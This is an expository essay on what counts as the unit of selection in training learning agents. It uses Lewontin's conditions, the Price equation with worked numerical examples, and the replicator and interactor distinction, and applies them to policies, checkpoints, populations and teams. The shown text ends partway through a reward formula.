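# What is selected when learning agents are trained: policies, checkpoints, reward modules, teams or populations

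## What is a unit of selection, and what is there to select in agent training?

In evolutionary biology, a unit of selection is an entity on which natural selection acts. Organisms are the most familiar example, but biologists have argued for decades about whether selection acts on genes, cells, organisms or groups. They disagree partly because they use "unit" in different senses. *Units and Levels of Selection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) explains that some writers mean the replicator, whose structure is passed on when it is copied, and others mean the interactor, the whole entity that deals with its environment and does well or badly there.

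The same question arises for learning agents, which are computer programs that improve at a task through trial and error. Engineers who train them often speak of "selection", "fitness" and "evolution". But it is less obvious what selection would act on than in a flock of birds, because a training run contains many different things that a computer can vary, score, store, copy or delete.

### Lewontin's three conditions

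The question owes much of its modern form to the geneticist Richard Lewontin, whom the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd credits with the first systematic study of it (Lloyd (2010), in *Units and Levels of Selection*). Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, asked at which levels of biological organisation natural selection can act, and how effective it is at each. To answer, Lewontin first boiled Darwin's theory down to three conditions:

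1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential reproduction: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heritability: parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more.

Lewontin argued that the population will evolve while all three conditions hold. In 1985 he reworded the third in terms of traits, so that it required offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. That version is easier to check because it only requires comparing parents with offspring.

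A drought in the Galápagos illustrates the conditions. Almost no rain fell on the small island of Daphne Major between March 1976 and January 1978. Biologists had been ringing and measuring the island's finches since 1973, so they knew which birds died. *Systematics and micro-evolution* (Grant, 1992) reports that 97 of 640 ringed medium ground finches survived. Large birds fared better than small ones, in part because the small seeds ran out and a deep beak could crack the big, hard seeds that remained. The average beak was about 5% deeper after the drought than before.

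The pattern of deaths could change beak depth in the next generation only if beak depth was heritable. Grant gives a heritability of 0.79, which means that about four fifths of a difference between parents reappeared between their offspring. The inherited change in beak depth was about 4%. For overall body size, Grant's heritability multiplied by the strength of selection predicted a rise of 0.40 standard deviations, and the birds born in 1978 showed a rise of 0.36.

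If beak depth had depended on diet alone, the drought could have killed exactly the same birds without changing the next generation's beaks. Losos makes the same point in *Evolution Happens More Quickly Than You Think* with the example of bodybuilders, whose children don't necessarily have big muscles.

### Which kinds of thing can meet them

Lewontin deliberately kept the conditions general. They don't require genes, since any correlation between parent and offspring will do, including one that comes from culture. They also don't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

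The conditions also don't specify what an "individual" is. Lewontin pointed out that if we replace the word with "population", they describe how one population can increase its share of a species at the expense of others. The same substitution works for genes, species, ecosystems and even the molecules that preceded life. Whether selection actually acts at a given level has to be settled by evidence, and Lewontin complained that there was hardly any for most levels.

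One of the few good cases involves selection at three levels. House mice carry a gene variant known as *t*. A male with one copy should pass it on through half of his sperm, but about 85% of his effective sperm carry it, so selection within the animal favors *t* over the alternative variant. Males with two copies are sterile, so selection among organisms works against *t*. Because mice breed in very small groups dominated by one or two males, a group sometimes ends up with only sterile males. That group dies out, and its *t* genes disappear with it. How common *t* is among mice depends on all three processes, so a prediction based only on selection among organisms would be wrong.

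Later writers have applied the conditions beyond biology. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies a similar trio to memes, languages, legal systems and AI agents. It counts differences in agents' algorithms, data and computing resources as variation, and developers' ability to adapt agents from previous versions as inheritance. This is rather loose, because a "previous version" might be a file of weights, a recipe for training or a whole product, and a developer can copy any of these while changing the others. Identifying what selection acts on therefore requires looking at how training works.

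### How a learning agent is trained

In reinforcement learning, the relevant branch of machine learning, an agent observes its environment, acts, and observes again. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and the numbers inside the network are its parameters, or weights. A reward is a number that measures the value of taking a given action in a given situation. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) states the goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

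Training usually gets there by gradient descent. The algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would improve the result, shifts every parameter a little in that direction, and repeats. (Strictly speaking it *descends* when it reduces an error and *ascends* when it increases a reward, but the procedure is the same apart from a sign.)

A toy case makes this concrete. The agents in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) have one parameter per action, and the larger the parameter, the likelier the action. For an episode (one run through the task) that lasts a single step, the update is

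$$\Delta\psi = \alpha R\,(e_a - \pi)$$

where $\psi$ is the list of parameters, $\pi$ the list of current action probabilities, $e_a$ a list with a 1 for the action taken and 0 for every other, $R$ the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ the size of the step. Take two actions, both parameters at zero, so that each action has a probability of one half. The agent happens to choose the first and receives a reward of 3. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first parameter rises by 0.15 and the second falls by 0.15, and the probability of the first action goes from 50% to about 57%. The computer then writes the new numbers over the old ones. There was one agent before the step and there is one agent after it.

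The step size $\alpha$, or learning rate, is a hyperparameter, a setting of the training process that gradient descent does not change. The number of attempts an agent makes at each task between updates is another. A bad choice of hyperparameters can make training stall or collapse. Engineers also save checkpoints, copies of the parameters at one moment of training, so that they can go back to an earlier state or start something new from it.

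Researchers often train many agents at once, and a set of agents trained this way is called a population. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of a language model side by side on puzzles, mathematics and office-assistant tasks. They used population-based training, which replaces worse members of the population with copies of better ones and changes the copies' hyperparameters.

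The members of a team act together in one episode, whereas the members of a population can each work on the task alone. *FairTest* (2026) gives the example of three predators in a chase. At every step, each predator picks a direction, and the three choices form a joint action that determines what happens next. Each predator collects its own rewards, but those typically depend on what the other two did.

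Some training set-ups also have a reward module, a separate network that supplies some of the reward from which the policy learns.

### Score and fitness

Biologists use "fitness" to describe how many offspring an organism has or can be expected to have, rather than its health and vigor, as in ordinary speech. Peter Godfrey-Smith's chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* distinguishes realized fitness from expected fitness. Realized fitness is the number of offspring an organism actually has, so even a healthy, vigorous animal that leaves none has a realized fitness of zero. Expected fitness is the number it would have on average, given its chances. An organism with a half chance of no offspring and a half chance of ten has an expected fitness of five.

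Machine-learning papers use the word "fitness" differently. For Xu and colleagues, an agent's "fitness" is its current checkpoint's result on a set of validation tasks. *Score* is a clearer word for that. A high score often leads to many copies, which is presumably why the two are confused, but whether it does depends entirely on the copying rule.

Xu and colleagues' comparison group shows that score and fitness can differ widely. Alongside the population, they trained eight language models independently, with no copying between them. At least one of the eight must have had the group's top score, but its fitness and expected fitness were both zero, because no step in the procedure could have given it a descendant.

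Score and fitness can also differ where copying takes place. In the population, a learner that falls far enough behind the best one copies a donor's weights. The computer draws the donor at random from a pool containing the top 30% of current learners and up to ten earlier records that did at least as well as the current best. Suppose only one learner falls that far behind, and the computer draws the runner-up as its donor. The runner-up then has one offspring and the top scorer has none. The top scorer's expected fitness was above zero before the draw, because it could have been chosen, but its realized fitness was zero.

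*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, included a similar rule. An agent in the bottom 20% copies the weights and hyperparameters of an agent drawn at random from the top 20%. In the largest populations, which had 80 members, each of the top 16 agents has a one-in-16 chance of being copied at each draw, however much their scores differ, and lower-ranked agents cannot be copied.

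The same slippage appears in more theoretical work. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats language models as evolving organisms and equates their fitness with benchmark performance. But the argument that selection operates among models also needs the premise, which Dalla Riva states, that the more successful a model is in use, the more likely developers are to keep it, copy it or build its successor from it. Benchmark scores are a decent proxy for fitness where that premise is true, but not if developers keep building on a weaker model because it is cheap to run.

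### The candidates, and why it matters which one is right

Six things in agent training might be units of selection, and each comes with its own difficulty.

- **A single policy.** Gradient descent changes it over and over, but one policy is not obviously a population of anything. Dalla Riva classes this kind of change as development, closer to an animal growing up than to a species evolving.
- **The members of a trained population.** Here the computer really does copy some agents over others. An agent has both weights and hyperparameters, though, and the two need not travel together.
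- **Saved checkpoints.** A checkpoint can become the starting point for new agents. It can also sit untouched on a disk for years.
- **Reward modules.** They shape what a policy learns, but a training procedure may or may not copy them separately from the policy.
- **Teams.** A team can have a joint score even if the computer only ever copies its members one at a time.
- **Whole populations.** These would have to leave descendant populations of their own, which is a lot to ask of most training runs.

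The choice of unit matters in practice because selection spreads a trait only if it helps whatever the algorithm copies. The standard test is cooperation in social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, each agent has a short-term incentive to act selfishly, but if all of them do, their total reward is lower than if they had cooperated.

Changing what is copied can change which behavior spreads, even when the game and the strategies stay the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If a computer copies individual agents according to their own points, defection spreads, because a defector earns more than a cooperator would with the same partner. If it copies whole pairs according to their joint points, cooperation spreads,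 because a pair of cooperators has 6 points, a mixed pair has 5 and a pair of defectors has 2.

Lewontin illustrated the biological version of this with a bank run. If a bank is short of funds, each depositor benefits from withdrawing quickly, but if they all do so, the bank fails. Similarly, selection among individuals within a group tends to undo cooperation even when the group would be better off with it. Some biologists therefore turned to selection between groups to explain cooperative behaviour. Lewontin reported that others thought selection among individuals and among relatives could account for nearly all of it.

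Something similar happens to language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used standard reinforcement learning to train several models, each on its own reward, in three two-player social dilemmas. One was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the name and labels removed. Although the models had cooperative habits from earlier training, their average rewards settled at the level of greedy play in all three games. Gradient descent altered each agent's parameters in place, and nobody copied one agent over another because it had earned more. Whether this counts as selection at all depends on how strictly one reads Lewontin's conditions.

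## What must hold for selection to act, and how is it measured?

Lewontin's two versions of the heritability condition can give different answers about the same population. The 1970 version requires heritable fitness, while the later one requires heritable traits. Godfrey-Smith (2007) gives a simple case in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Tall individuals in one generation have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. In the next generation, height makes no difference to the number of offspring. Fitness is not heritable, because the children of tall parents have no more offspring than the children of short parents, but the population still gets taller. The later version gives the right answer here. The same could easily happen in a training run if engineers changed the task after the first round of copying.

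The 1970 version does better in another case, where a gene has two variants and individuals with one of each are of middling height and leave the most offspring. The population settles into a stable mix of short, middling and tall individuals. Short parents still tend to have short children, and middling individuals still have the most children, so the later conditions all hold even though the mix stays the same. The 1970 version correctly predicts no change because it requires parents' and offspring's fitness to be correlated, and Lewontin had noticed in 1970 that they are uncorrelated at such an equilibrium.

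### Cases that break the conditions

Godfrey-Smith worked through nine problem cases, and some of them are awkward for any short list of conditions.

One, which he took from the philosopher Robert Brandon, involves biased inheritance. A population has two large individuals and two small ones. One large individual leaves two large offspring, and the other leaves one small offspring. One small individual leaves one small offspring, and the other leaves none. Size varies, large parents have three offspring to the small parents' one, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. But the new generation again has two large and two small members, because the large parents' small offspring cancels out their reproductive advantage.

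Inheritance can also fail in the individuals who reproduce most. Suppose a population has three short individuals (height 1) and three tall ones (height 2). All the short ones and two of the tall ones leave one offspring each, identical to themselves. The third tall one leaves seven, of which four are tall and three short. On average, tall parents have more offspring and taller offspring, but the mean height is 1.5 in both generations. The usual heritability figure is misleading here because it weights all parents equally, regardless of how many offspring they have. Weighting parents by their number of offspring makes the figure more relevant, but heritability is then no longer measured separately from fitness.

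Selection can also keep a population unchanged. Suppose individuals of medium height have the most offspring, but those offspring vary in height and replenish the short and tall groups. In Godfrey-Smith's asexual version, both height and fitness are heritable, so both of Lewontin's formulations wrongly predict change.

Population-based training could produce something similar. If an intermediate learning rate works best, the algorithm will keep copying agents that have one, while its random changes to the copies' hyperparameters spread the values out again. The average learning rate could stay flat for the whole run even though learning rates affected which agents the algorithm copied.

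The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* argues that a process that keeps a population stable should still be called selection, since biologists explain stable and changing populations with the same models. Darwin, for example, used his theory to explain why some plant species keep two forms of flower. So a flat average isn't good evidence that no selection is going on.

A population can also evolve without meeting the conditions. Suppose every individual splits into two exact copies of itself, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual has two offspring, but type A doubles every day while type B grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day, so A makes up a growing share of the population. For agents copied at different intervals, copies per hour would therefore be a better measure than copies per agent.

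Culling is harder to classify. If a disease kills more Bs than As and none reproduce, As make up a larger share of the population. Godfrey-Smith regards this as part of selection but not enough on its own. Stopping the worst half of a set of training runs without copying any of the others is culling in this sense.

### Two repaired versions

Godfrey-Smith concluded that no short statement can both cover every case and reliably predict change, so he wrote two.

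Broadly defined, evolution by natural selection is change that happens because members of a population vary, their differences make them reproduce at different rates, and their offspring inherit those differences. We can use this definition to classify a change that has occurred, but it doesn't guarantee that any change will occur.

The narrow one is a recipe. In a population with separate generations, a trait will evolve by natural selection if:

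1. the trait varies;
2. it covaries with the number of offspring, partly because it affects that number;
3. the variation is heritable, and inheritance doesn't push it in one direction.

The third condition rules out Brandon's case. The second rules out the population kept stable by its members of middling height, because neither tall nor short individuals have an overall advantage in that population.

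Neither version requires variation to be random, and Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant. So agents can pass the test even if an engineer wrote the copying rule or the differences between them didn't arise by chance.

### The Price equation

The covariance in the recipe measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. George Price made it the centre of a general account of selection (Frank 1995, *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*).

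Price (1970) wanted an equation that would work for things other than genes. One of his examples was a course that students with higher IQs are more likely to pass. The covariance between IQ and the chance of passing gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who start the course and those who pass it, as long as the course doesn't change anyone's IQ. If it does, the equation needs another term.

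The derivation of the full equation starts with $n$ agents. Agent $i$ has a trait value $z_i$ and leaves $w_i$ copies. Its copies have an average trait value of $z_i + \Delta z_i$, so $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between their average and their parent's value. A bar and the letter E both stand for an average over the original agents.

The agents leave $n\bar{w}$ copies in total. To get the copies' mean trait value, add up their values parent by parent and divide by that total:

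$$\bar{z}' = \frac{\sum_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i)}{n\bar{w}} = \frac{E(wz)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Then subtract the old mean, $\bar{z}$, which is the same as $\bar{w}\bar{z}/\bar{w}$:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{E(wz) - \bar{w}\bar{z}}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The top of the first fraction is the covariance of $w$ and $z$, by definition. So

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

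The first term is the change due to selection. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies, and zero if all agents have the same trait value or leave the same number of copies.

The second term is the change during transmission, i.e. the average difference between parents and their copies, with each parent weighted by its number of copies. For learning agents it includes any random alterations to the copies and whatever they learn before the next measurement. (Whether gradient learning might itself be a form of selection is a separate question; *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the equation to learning algorithms as well as to natural selection.)

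The derivation requires us to assign each descendant to its ancestor, however little the two resemble each other, as Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. The equation still holds if we count an agent that survives as its own descendant, so the selection term can be positive even if nothing reproduced.

### Four agents

Suppose four agents play a game, and the trait we measure is how often each one cooperates. The computer copies some of them and deletes the originals. Learning then lowers each copy's cooperation rate by 0.05.

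| Agent | Cooperation rate | Copies | Rate of each copy after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | none |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.8 | 2 | 0.75 |

The mean rate starts at 0.5, and the mean number of copies is 1. Multiplying each agent's rate by its number of copies gives 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.6, which average 0.65. The covariance is therefore 0.65 − (1 × 0.5) = 0.15, which is selection's contribution. Every copy lost 0.05, so transmission contributes −0.05. The mean should rise by 0.10 to 0.6, which matches the average of the last column (0.35, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.75).

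If learning had lowered each copy's cooperation by 0.15, the mean would have stayed at 0.5. If it had lowered it by 0.20, the mean would have fallen to 0.45, even though selection favored cooperators just as strongly. A graph of average cooperation over a training run can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of learning. To separate them, we need to know which agent each copy came from and measure the copies before and after they learn.

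Bourrat, in *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, shows where Lewontin's conditions appear in the equation. When the mean number of copies is 1, it becomes

$$\Delta\bar{z} = h\,\beta\,\text{Var}(z) + E(\Delta z)$$

where $\text{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the trait, $\beta$ is the slope of the line that best predicts copies from the trait, and $h$ is heritability, the slope of the line that best predicts the copies' trait from their parent's. These are variation, differential reproduction and heritability, and if any of them is zero, so is their product. Here the variance is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 3, so an extra 0.1 of cooperation goes with 0.3 of an extra copy. If A's copies would also have lost 0.05, $h$ is 1. The product is 0.15, as before.

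This version assumes that an agent's number of copies is unrelated to how far its copies depart from the heritability line. The tall parent with seven mixed offspring violates that assumption, which is why three numbers that looked fine did not predict what happened to height.

### How much the equation can tell us

Selection and transmission can't always be separated cleanly. Suppose that learning leaves the copies of B and C unchanged but lowers each of D's two copies by 0.1. The mean still ends at 0.6, and the Price equation still gives +0.15 for selection and −0.05 for transmission. But the philosopher Samir Okasha prefers to measure selection by the covariance between an agent's number of copies and its *copies'* trait. If A's copies would have kept A's rate, this gives +0.125 for selection and −0.025 for transmission. The two methods differ by 0.025 because D both left the most copies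 and was the only agent whose copies changed, so that amount belongs to both processes.

Godfrey-Smith doesn't think either split is better in principle, but he rejects Okasha's claim that the covariance with offspring's traits is the fundamental condition for selection. Suppose all the parents have the same amount of some trait, and those with more offspring happen to have offspring with more of it. Okasha's covariance is positive, but selection can't have acted on differences that the parents didn't have. I think this is a good objection, and it favors keeping the parent's trait in the formula.

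Frank also quotes critics, including Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen, who make the more basic complaint that Price's equation is a tautology, like the advice that to win at football you must score more goals than your opponent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know. In Gardner's view, the equation defines selection and was never meant to predict it.

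It can't predict much by itself because, as Frank's 1995 paper explains, it gives the next generation's mean but not the information needed to apply it again. The four copies average 0.6, but we can't work out the next covariance until we know which of them the computer will copy.

The equation is still useful for checking the common assumption that selection must make a population fitter over time. If the trait $z$ is fitness itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. So average fitness can't fall if offspring always have exactly their parents' fitness. Biologists usually call this result Fisher's fundamental theorem.

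But transmission can undo the effect of selection. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models programs that design their own successors while humans decide which ones get computing resources. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so the transmission term can be large. In the simplest case, each program designs only one successor, so there is nothing to select between, and fitness can fall to zero. Harris proves that fitness climbs to the highest reachable value, but the proof also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy of itself.

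### Covariance without causation

In the four-agent example, the agents that cooperated more left more copies. It doesn't follow that they left more copies *because* they cooperated.

They might just have been lucky. Suppose the computer ignored the agents' behavior and drew lots to decide which agent would get two copies and which would get none. There are 12 possible results, and one of them is the result in the table, so chance alone would produce a selection term of +0.15 about 8% of the time. Half of all draws would produce a positive term. Biologists call this kind of change drift.

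Luck can also affect the scores. If the computer tests each agent on only a few episodes, D may get the top score just because it met unusually easy partners. The computer will still copy D, because the engineers intended it to copy the top scorer.

Or cooperation may have spread only because it came with another trait. Perhaps the cooperative agents were also better at navigating, and only navigation affected the score. Cooperation would then spread without having helped. I expect this is common in agent training, because copying a network's weights copies everything the network does, useful or not.

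One remedy is to replace the actual number of copies with the expected number, as Gardner does to remove the effects of chance. Okasha similarly splits the covariance into a part due to expected fitness, which he attributes to selection, and a part due to deviations from it, which he attributes to drift. Godfrey-Smith objects that a match between expected and actual numbers doesn't show how those numbers came about. In hitchhiking, for example, good navigators have a higher expected number of copies, so if they also tend to cooperate, cooperation covaries with expected fitness. Godfrey-Smith's recipe therefore requires that the trait helped cause the difference in offspring.

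Biologists studying natural populations can't easily tell the traits that selection acts on from other traits correlated with them. Kingsolver and Schemske (1991) called this problem the primary obstacle to studying selection in those populations. Researchers commonly measure many traits and use multiple regression to estimate how each one relates to fitness while the others are held constant. This can separate cooperation from navigation if they have measured both, but it can't correct for a trait they didn't measure. Svensson (2023) reports that the resulting debates about causality continue.

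Philosophers haven't settled how to interpret the Price equation causally. Okasha and Otsuka (2020), in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only if we add substantive assumptions about what causes what. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, replies that Okasha and Otsuka point to cases where hidden common causes make the effects impossible to estimate, but then set this difficulty aside for simplicity.

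### Change the trait and rerun

Field biologists can alter some traits by hand, but not many others. For example, nobody can rerun the drought on Daphne Major with the same finches but shallower beaks. Experimenters can come very close to this kind of rerun with learning agents.

Suppose the experimenter saved all four agents just before the computer scored them. The experimenter could first repeat the scoring and copying many times, changing only the random numbers. The average number of copies each agent leaves estimates its expected fitness. If D averages about one copy, its two copies in the original run were probably luck.

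If D keeps averaging close to two copies, luck is not the explanation, but cooperation might still be hitchhiking on another trait. To check, the experimenter can lower D's cooperation rate from 0.8 to 0.2, keep everything else about D the same, and repeat the scoring and copying many times. If D then leaves fewer copies on average, cooperation was helping it get copied. If D's average stays the same, something else was responsible, and the experimenter can test navigation the same way.

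It is hard to change how often D cooperates without changing anything else. Retraining D to cooperate less would change weights that may also affect how it navigates. It is cleaner to leave the network as it is and override some of its choices to cooperate, though D may then face situations it never learned to handle. How much cooperation helps also depends on what the other agents do, so a result from these four agents might not hold for a population of defectors.

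Finally, the experimenter should count copies as well as compare scores, because cooperation could raise D's score without making the computer more likely to copy it.

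## Which thing is copied and which thing is tested?

Agent D's score depended on what it did in the game, but the computer copied its weights. Similarly, a deer outruns a wolf with its whole body but passes on only its genes. Biologists have called both the organism and the gene the unit of selection.

### Replicators, vehicles and interactors

Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that in sexual species the units of selection are genes. Sexual reproduction breaks up each animal's combination of genes after one generation, whereas a short stretch of DNA can last for many generations. Stephen Jay Gould replied that selection cannot act directly on single genes, because it acts on whole bodies, and bodies cannot be divided into parts that each come from one gene. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, traces the disagreement to the two men stressing different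 parts of Lewontin's recipe, with Dawkins stressing inheritance and Gould stressing differences in survival and reproduction.

Dawkins then named two roles, the replicator and the vehicle. A replicator is anything that is copied. A vehicle is a fairly distinct thing, such as an animal's body, that houses replicators and helps preserve and spread them.

The philosopher David Hull drew a similar distinction in 1980. In his later wording, a replicator is "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". An interactor "interacts as a cohesive whole with its environment", and this interaction causes some replicators to leave more copies than others.

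Dawkins and Hull disagree about whether bacteria and other asexual organisms can be replicators. Hull allows the whole bacterium to be one because it divides into two cells much like itself. Dawkins allows only its genome, partly because organisms generally can't pass on changes in their structure. Offspring inherit changes to the genome but not injuries to the body.

Suppose we apply Dawkins's test to a learning agent that has weights and a short-term memory of the current episode, and the computer saves only the weights. Learned changes to the weights will reach the agent's copies, but changes to the memory will not, so the weights pass the test and the running agent as a whole fails it. If the computer saved the memory too, the whole agent might pass.

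They also disagree about how much the second role matters. Dawkins eventually wrote that he "coined the term 'vehicle' not to praise it but to bury it". Hull considered the two roles equally important, and he did not require an interactor to house the replicators it affects. A gene can itself be an interactor, like the *t* variant in mice, which spreads through its effect on a male's sperm. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, took the opposite view to Dawkins and called interactors the causal unit of selection.

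### Lloyd's four questions

Two roles still didn't cover everything that biologists meant by "unit". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elisabeth Lloyd separates four questions:

1. What interacts with the environment, so that replicators spread at different rates?
2. What does the process copy?
3. What benefits from the process in the long run?
4. What comes to bear the adaptations that the process produces?

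Dawkins's answer to the third question is the replicator. His 1982 essay *Replicators and Vehicles* explains that wings are for flying and webs are for catching insects, but DNA isn't for anything. On this view, adaptations exist to preserve DNA.

Godfrey-Smith doubts that the third question, who benefits, has a factual answer of its own. Eyes help whole organisms to see, and this spreads the genes involved in making eyes. Once we know both facts, there is nothing left to discover about who "ultimately" benefited. This seems right, and *Units of Selection* (Suárez and Lloyd, 2023) leaves out the beneficiary when it lists at least three distinct meanings of "unit of selection".

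The fourth question depends on what counts as an adaptation. In the weak sense, it is any trait that selection has made more common, such as the dark color of peppered moths, which already existed before it spread on polluted trees. In the strong sense, it is good design that selection has built up over time, such as the beaks of different finch species, which suit each species' diet and fall outside the range found in the ancestral population.

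Confusing the first and fourth questions prolonged the argument over group selection. Critics such as John Maynard Smith took "group selection" to mean that groups evolve adaptations of their own. Others, following the geneticist Sewall Wright, meant only that some groups do better than others and that this changes which genes are common. In 1987 Maynard Smith acknowledged "some semantic confusion" and accepted part of the blame.

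### Does selection need a replicator?

Dawkins and Hull tended to treat replicators as essential to selection. Godfrey-Smith argues that they aren't, because Lewontin's conditions require offspring to resemble their parents but not to be copies of them. A child isn't a copy of either parent, but selection can still act on height if tall parents tend to have tall children.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives a numerical example with two asexual parents. The smaller parent has a size of 0.75 and three offspring, of sizes 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The larger has a size of 1 and four offspring, two of size 0.75 and two of size 1.25. Only one of the seven offspring is the same size as its parent. But the average size of each parent's offspring equals the parent's size, so heritability is 1, and mean size rises from 0.875 to 0.893 because the larger parent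 had more offspring. In another version, heritability is only 0.2, and the mean still rises, to 0.879.

One reply is that these cases mix selection with something like mutation, because offspring differ from their parents, and that the replicator describes what selection would do by itself. The Price equation can separate the two effects. In the version with low heritability, selection contributes about +0.018 and transmission about −0.014. But this population has a positive selection term without faithful copying, which Godfrey-Smith says is possible. The reply therefore supports treating replicators as a useful simplification, but not as a requirement for selection.

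The origin of life raises a further difficulty. Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave argue in *Selection without replicators* that genes evolved from molecules before there were any replicators. If selection produced the first replicators, it must have worked without them until then.

Agents could also evolve without anyone copying their weights. Suppose an engineer repeatedly picks the best player in a group and trains new networks, starting from random weights, to imitate its moves. The new networks' weights might be nothing like that player's, but good play would still pass from one generation to the next. Similarly, a young bird hears a song, stores it in its brain and later sings it to others, so the song alternates between sound waves and neural structures. Godfrey-Smith counts such songs as replicators, though less clear-cut ones than genes.

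Whether something counts as a copy also depends on how finely we describe it. If a computer copies a network and then trains the copy a little more, nearly every weight may change while the two networks still make the same moves. The second network is a copy if we compare moves but not if we compare exact weights, so we have to say which we are comparing.

### Does the offspring need its parent's matter?

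In Godfrey-Smith's definition of copying, Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in relevant respects and X helped to produce Y in a way that was responsible for the similarity. X doesn't have to do the copying. A page can't photocopy itself, but its contents explain what appears on the copy. Lewontin had complained that biologists call genes "self-replicating" when the cell's proteins do the copying, and Godfrey-Smith agrees that "replicatee" would often be a better word.

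The philosopher James Griesemer proposed a different concept, the reproducer. A reproducer's offspring need not resemble it, but they must contain some of its material and develop until they can reproduce. A dividing bacterium meets the first requirement because its material goes into the two new cells. Griesemer worried that a theory based only on information and similarity would leave out how one generation physically produces the next.

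Retroviruses are a problem for this view. An infected cell copies the virus's RNA into DNA, copies the DNA back into RNA, and builds a new coat. Godfrey-Smith points out that the descendant RNA is never a material part of the parent RNA, although retroviruses plainly evolve. Griesemer replies that the strands bind to each other during copying, and that this physical contact guides the flow of information. Griesemer also thinks Godfrey-Smith read too much into the requirement, whose main point was that parents cause their progeny.

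A copied weight file is a harder case than a retrovirus. One machine reads the stored numbers and sends signals, and another machine sets its own memory to match. No material from the first file ends up in the second, and the two storage devices never touch, so the reply about binding strands doesn't help. On the strict reading, the file has been copied but has not reproduced. It does meet the looser requirement that parents cause their progeny, because changing one weight in the original before the transfer changes the same weight in the copy.

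The looser requirement is enough for Lewontin's conditions, because they can be met whether the resemblance is passed on through a cell or over a cable. The file depends on outside machinery to copy it, so it is what Godfrey-Smith later called a scaffolded reproducer.

Copying requires causation as well as resemblance. Two machines that run the same training program from the same random starting point can end up with identical weights, but neither set is a copy of the other, because altering one has no effect on the other. Some philosophers have proposed a very broad concept, the "reconstitutor", which covers any structure that reappears in each generation, whatever makes it reappear, and so would seem to include these weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that without knowing what passes from whom to whom, we would struggle to predict how a population will evolve and could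 not use the Price equation.

### One weight file, four answers

Suppose a server holds two weight files, Red and Blue. A game program loads each file and runs it as an agent that gathers apples. Red's agent heads for apples as soon as they appear and collects 12, while Blue's agent wanders and collects 7. The server then sends a copy of Red to a second machine and deletes Blue.

The interactor is the running agent, not the file stored on disk, because only the running agent moves around the game and finds or misses apples.

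The replicator is the list of weights in the file. The copy on the second machine has the same weights as the original, and has them because of the original.

Dawkins would call Red's weights the beneficiary, because there are now two copies of them and none of Blue's. Someone else might pick Red's agents, because their habit gets them more apples, and no measurement could decide between the two answers.

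The running agent also bears the adaptation, since it is the thing that heads for apples. The habit is an adaptation in the weak sense, because copying made it more common, but not yet in the strong sense, because Red's agent had it before the server copied anything. A network might have acquired a very sophisticated skill through gradient descent, in which case copying would spread the skill without having produced it.

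Two engineers may agree about everything that happened here but name different units of selection, because one is asking what was copied (the file) and the other is asking what was tested (the agent).

Sometimes one object fills both roles. If the server copied networks from the memory of the running program, the same network would choose the moves and supply the structure for the copy, much like Hull's bacterium. A stored file can also be an interactor, because the file as a whole can succeed or fail. If the disk fills up and a clean-up program deletes the largest files, small files will survive and leave more copies, however badly their agents play.

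When a team receives a joint score, the interactor might be the whole team, while the replicators are still its members' separate files.

### Rewarding agents for the success of their "genes"

Some researchers have built the distinction into the rewards that agents learn from. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a list of numbers to serve as its genes, and treated these as the replicators. At each step, a living agent $i$ receives the reward

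$$r^i = \sum_j k(g^i, g^j)$$

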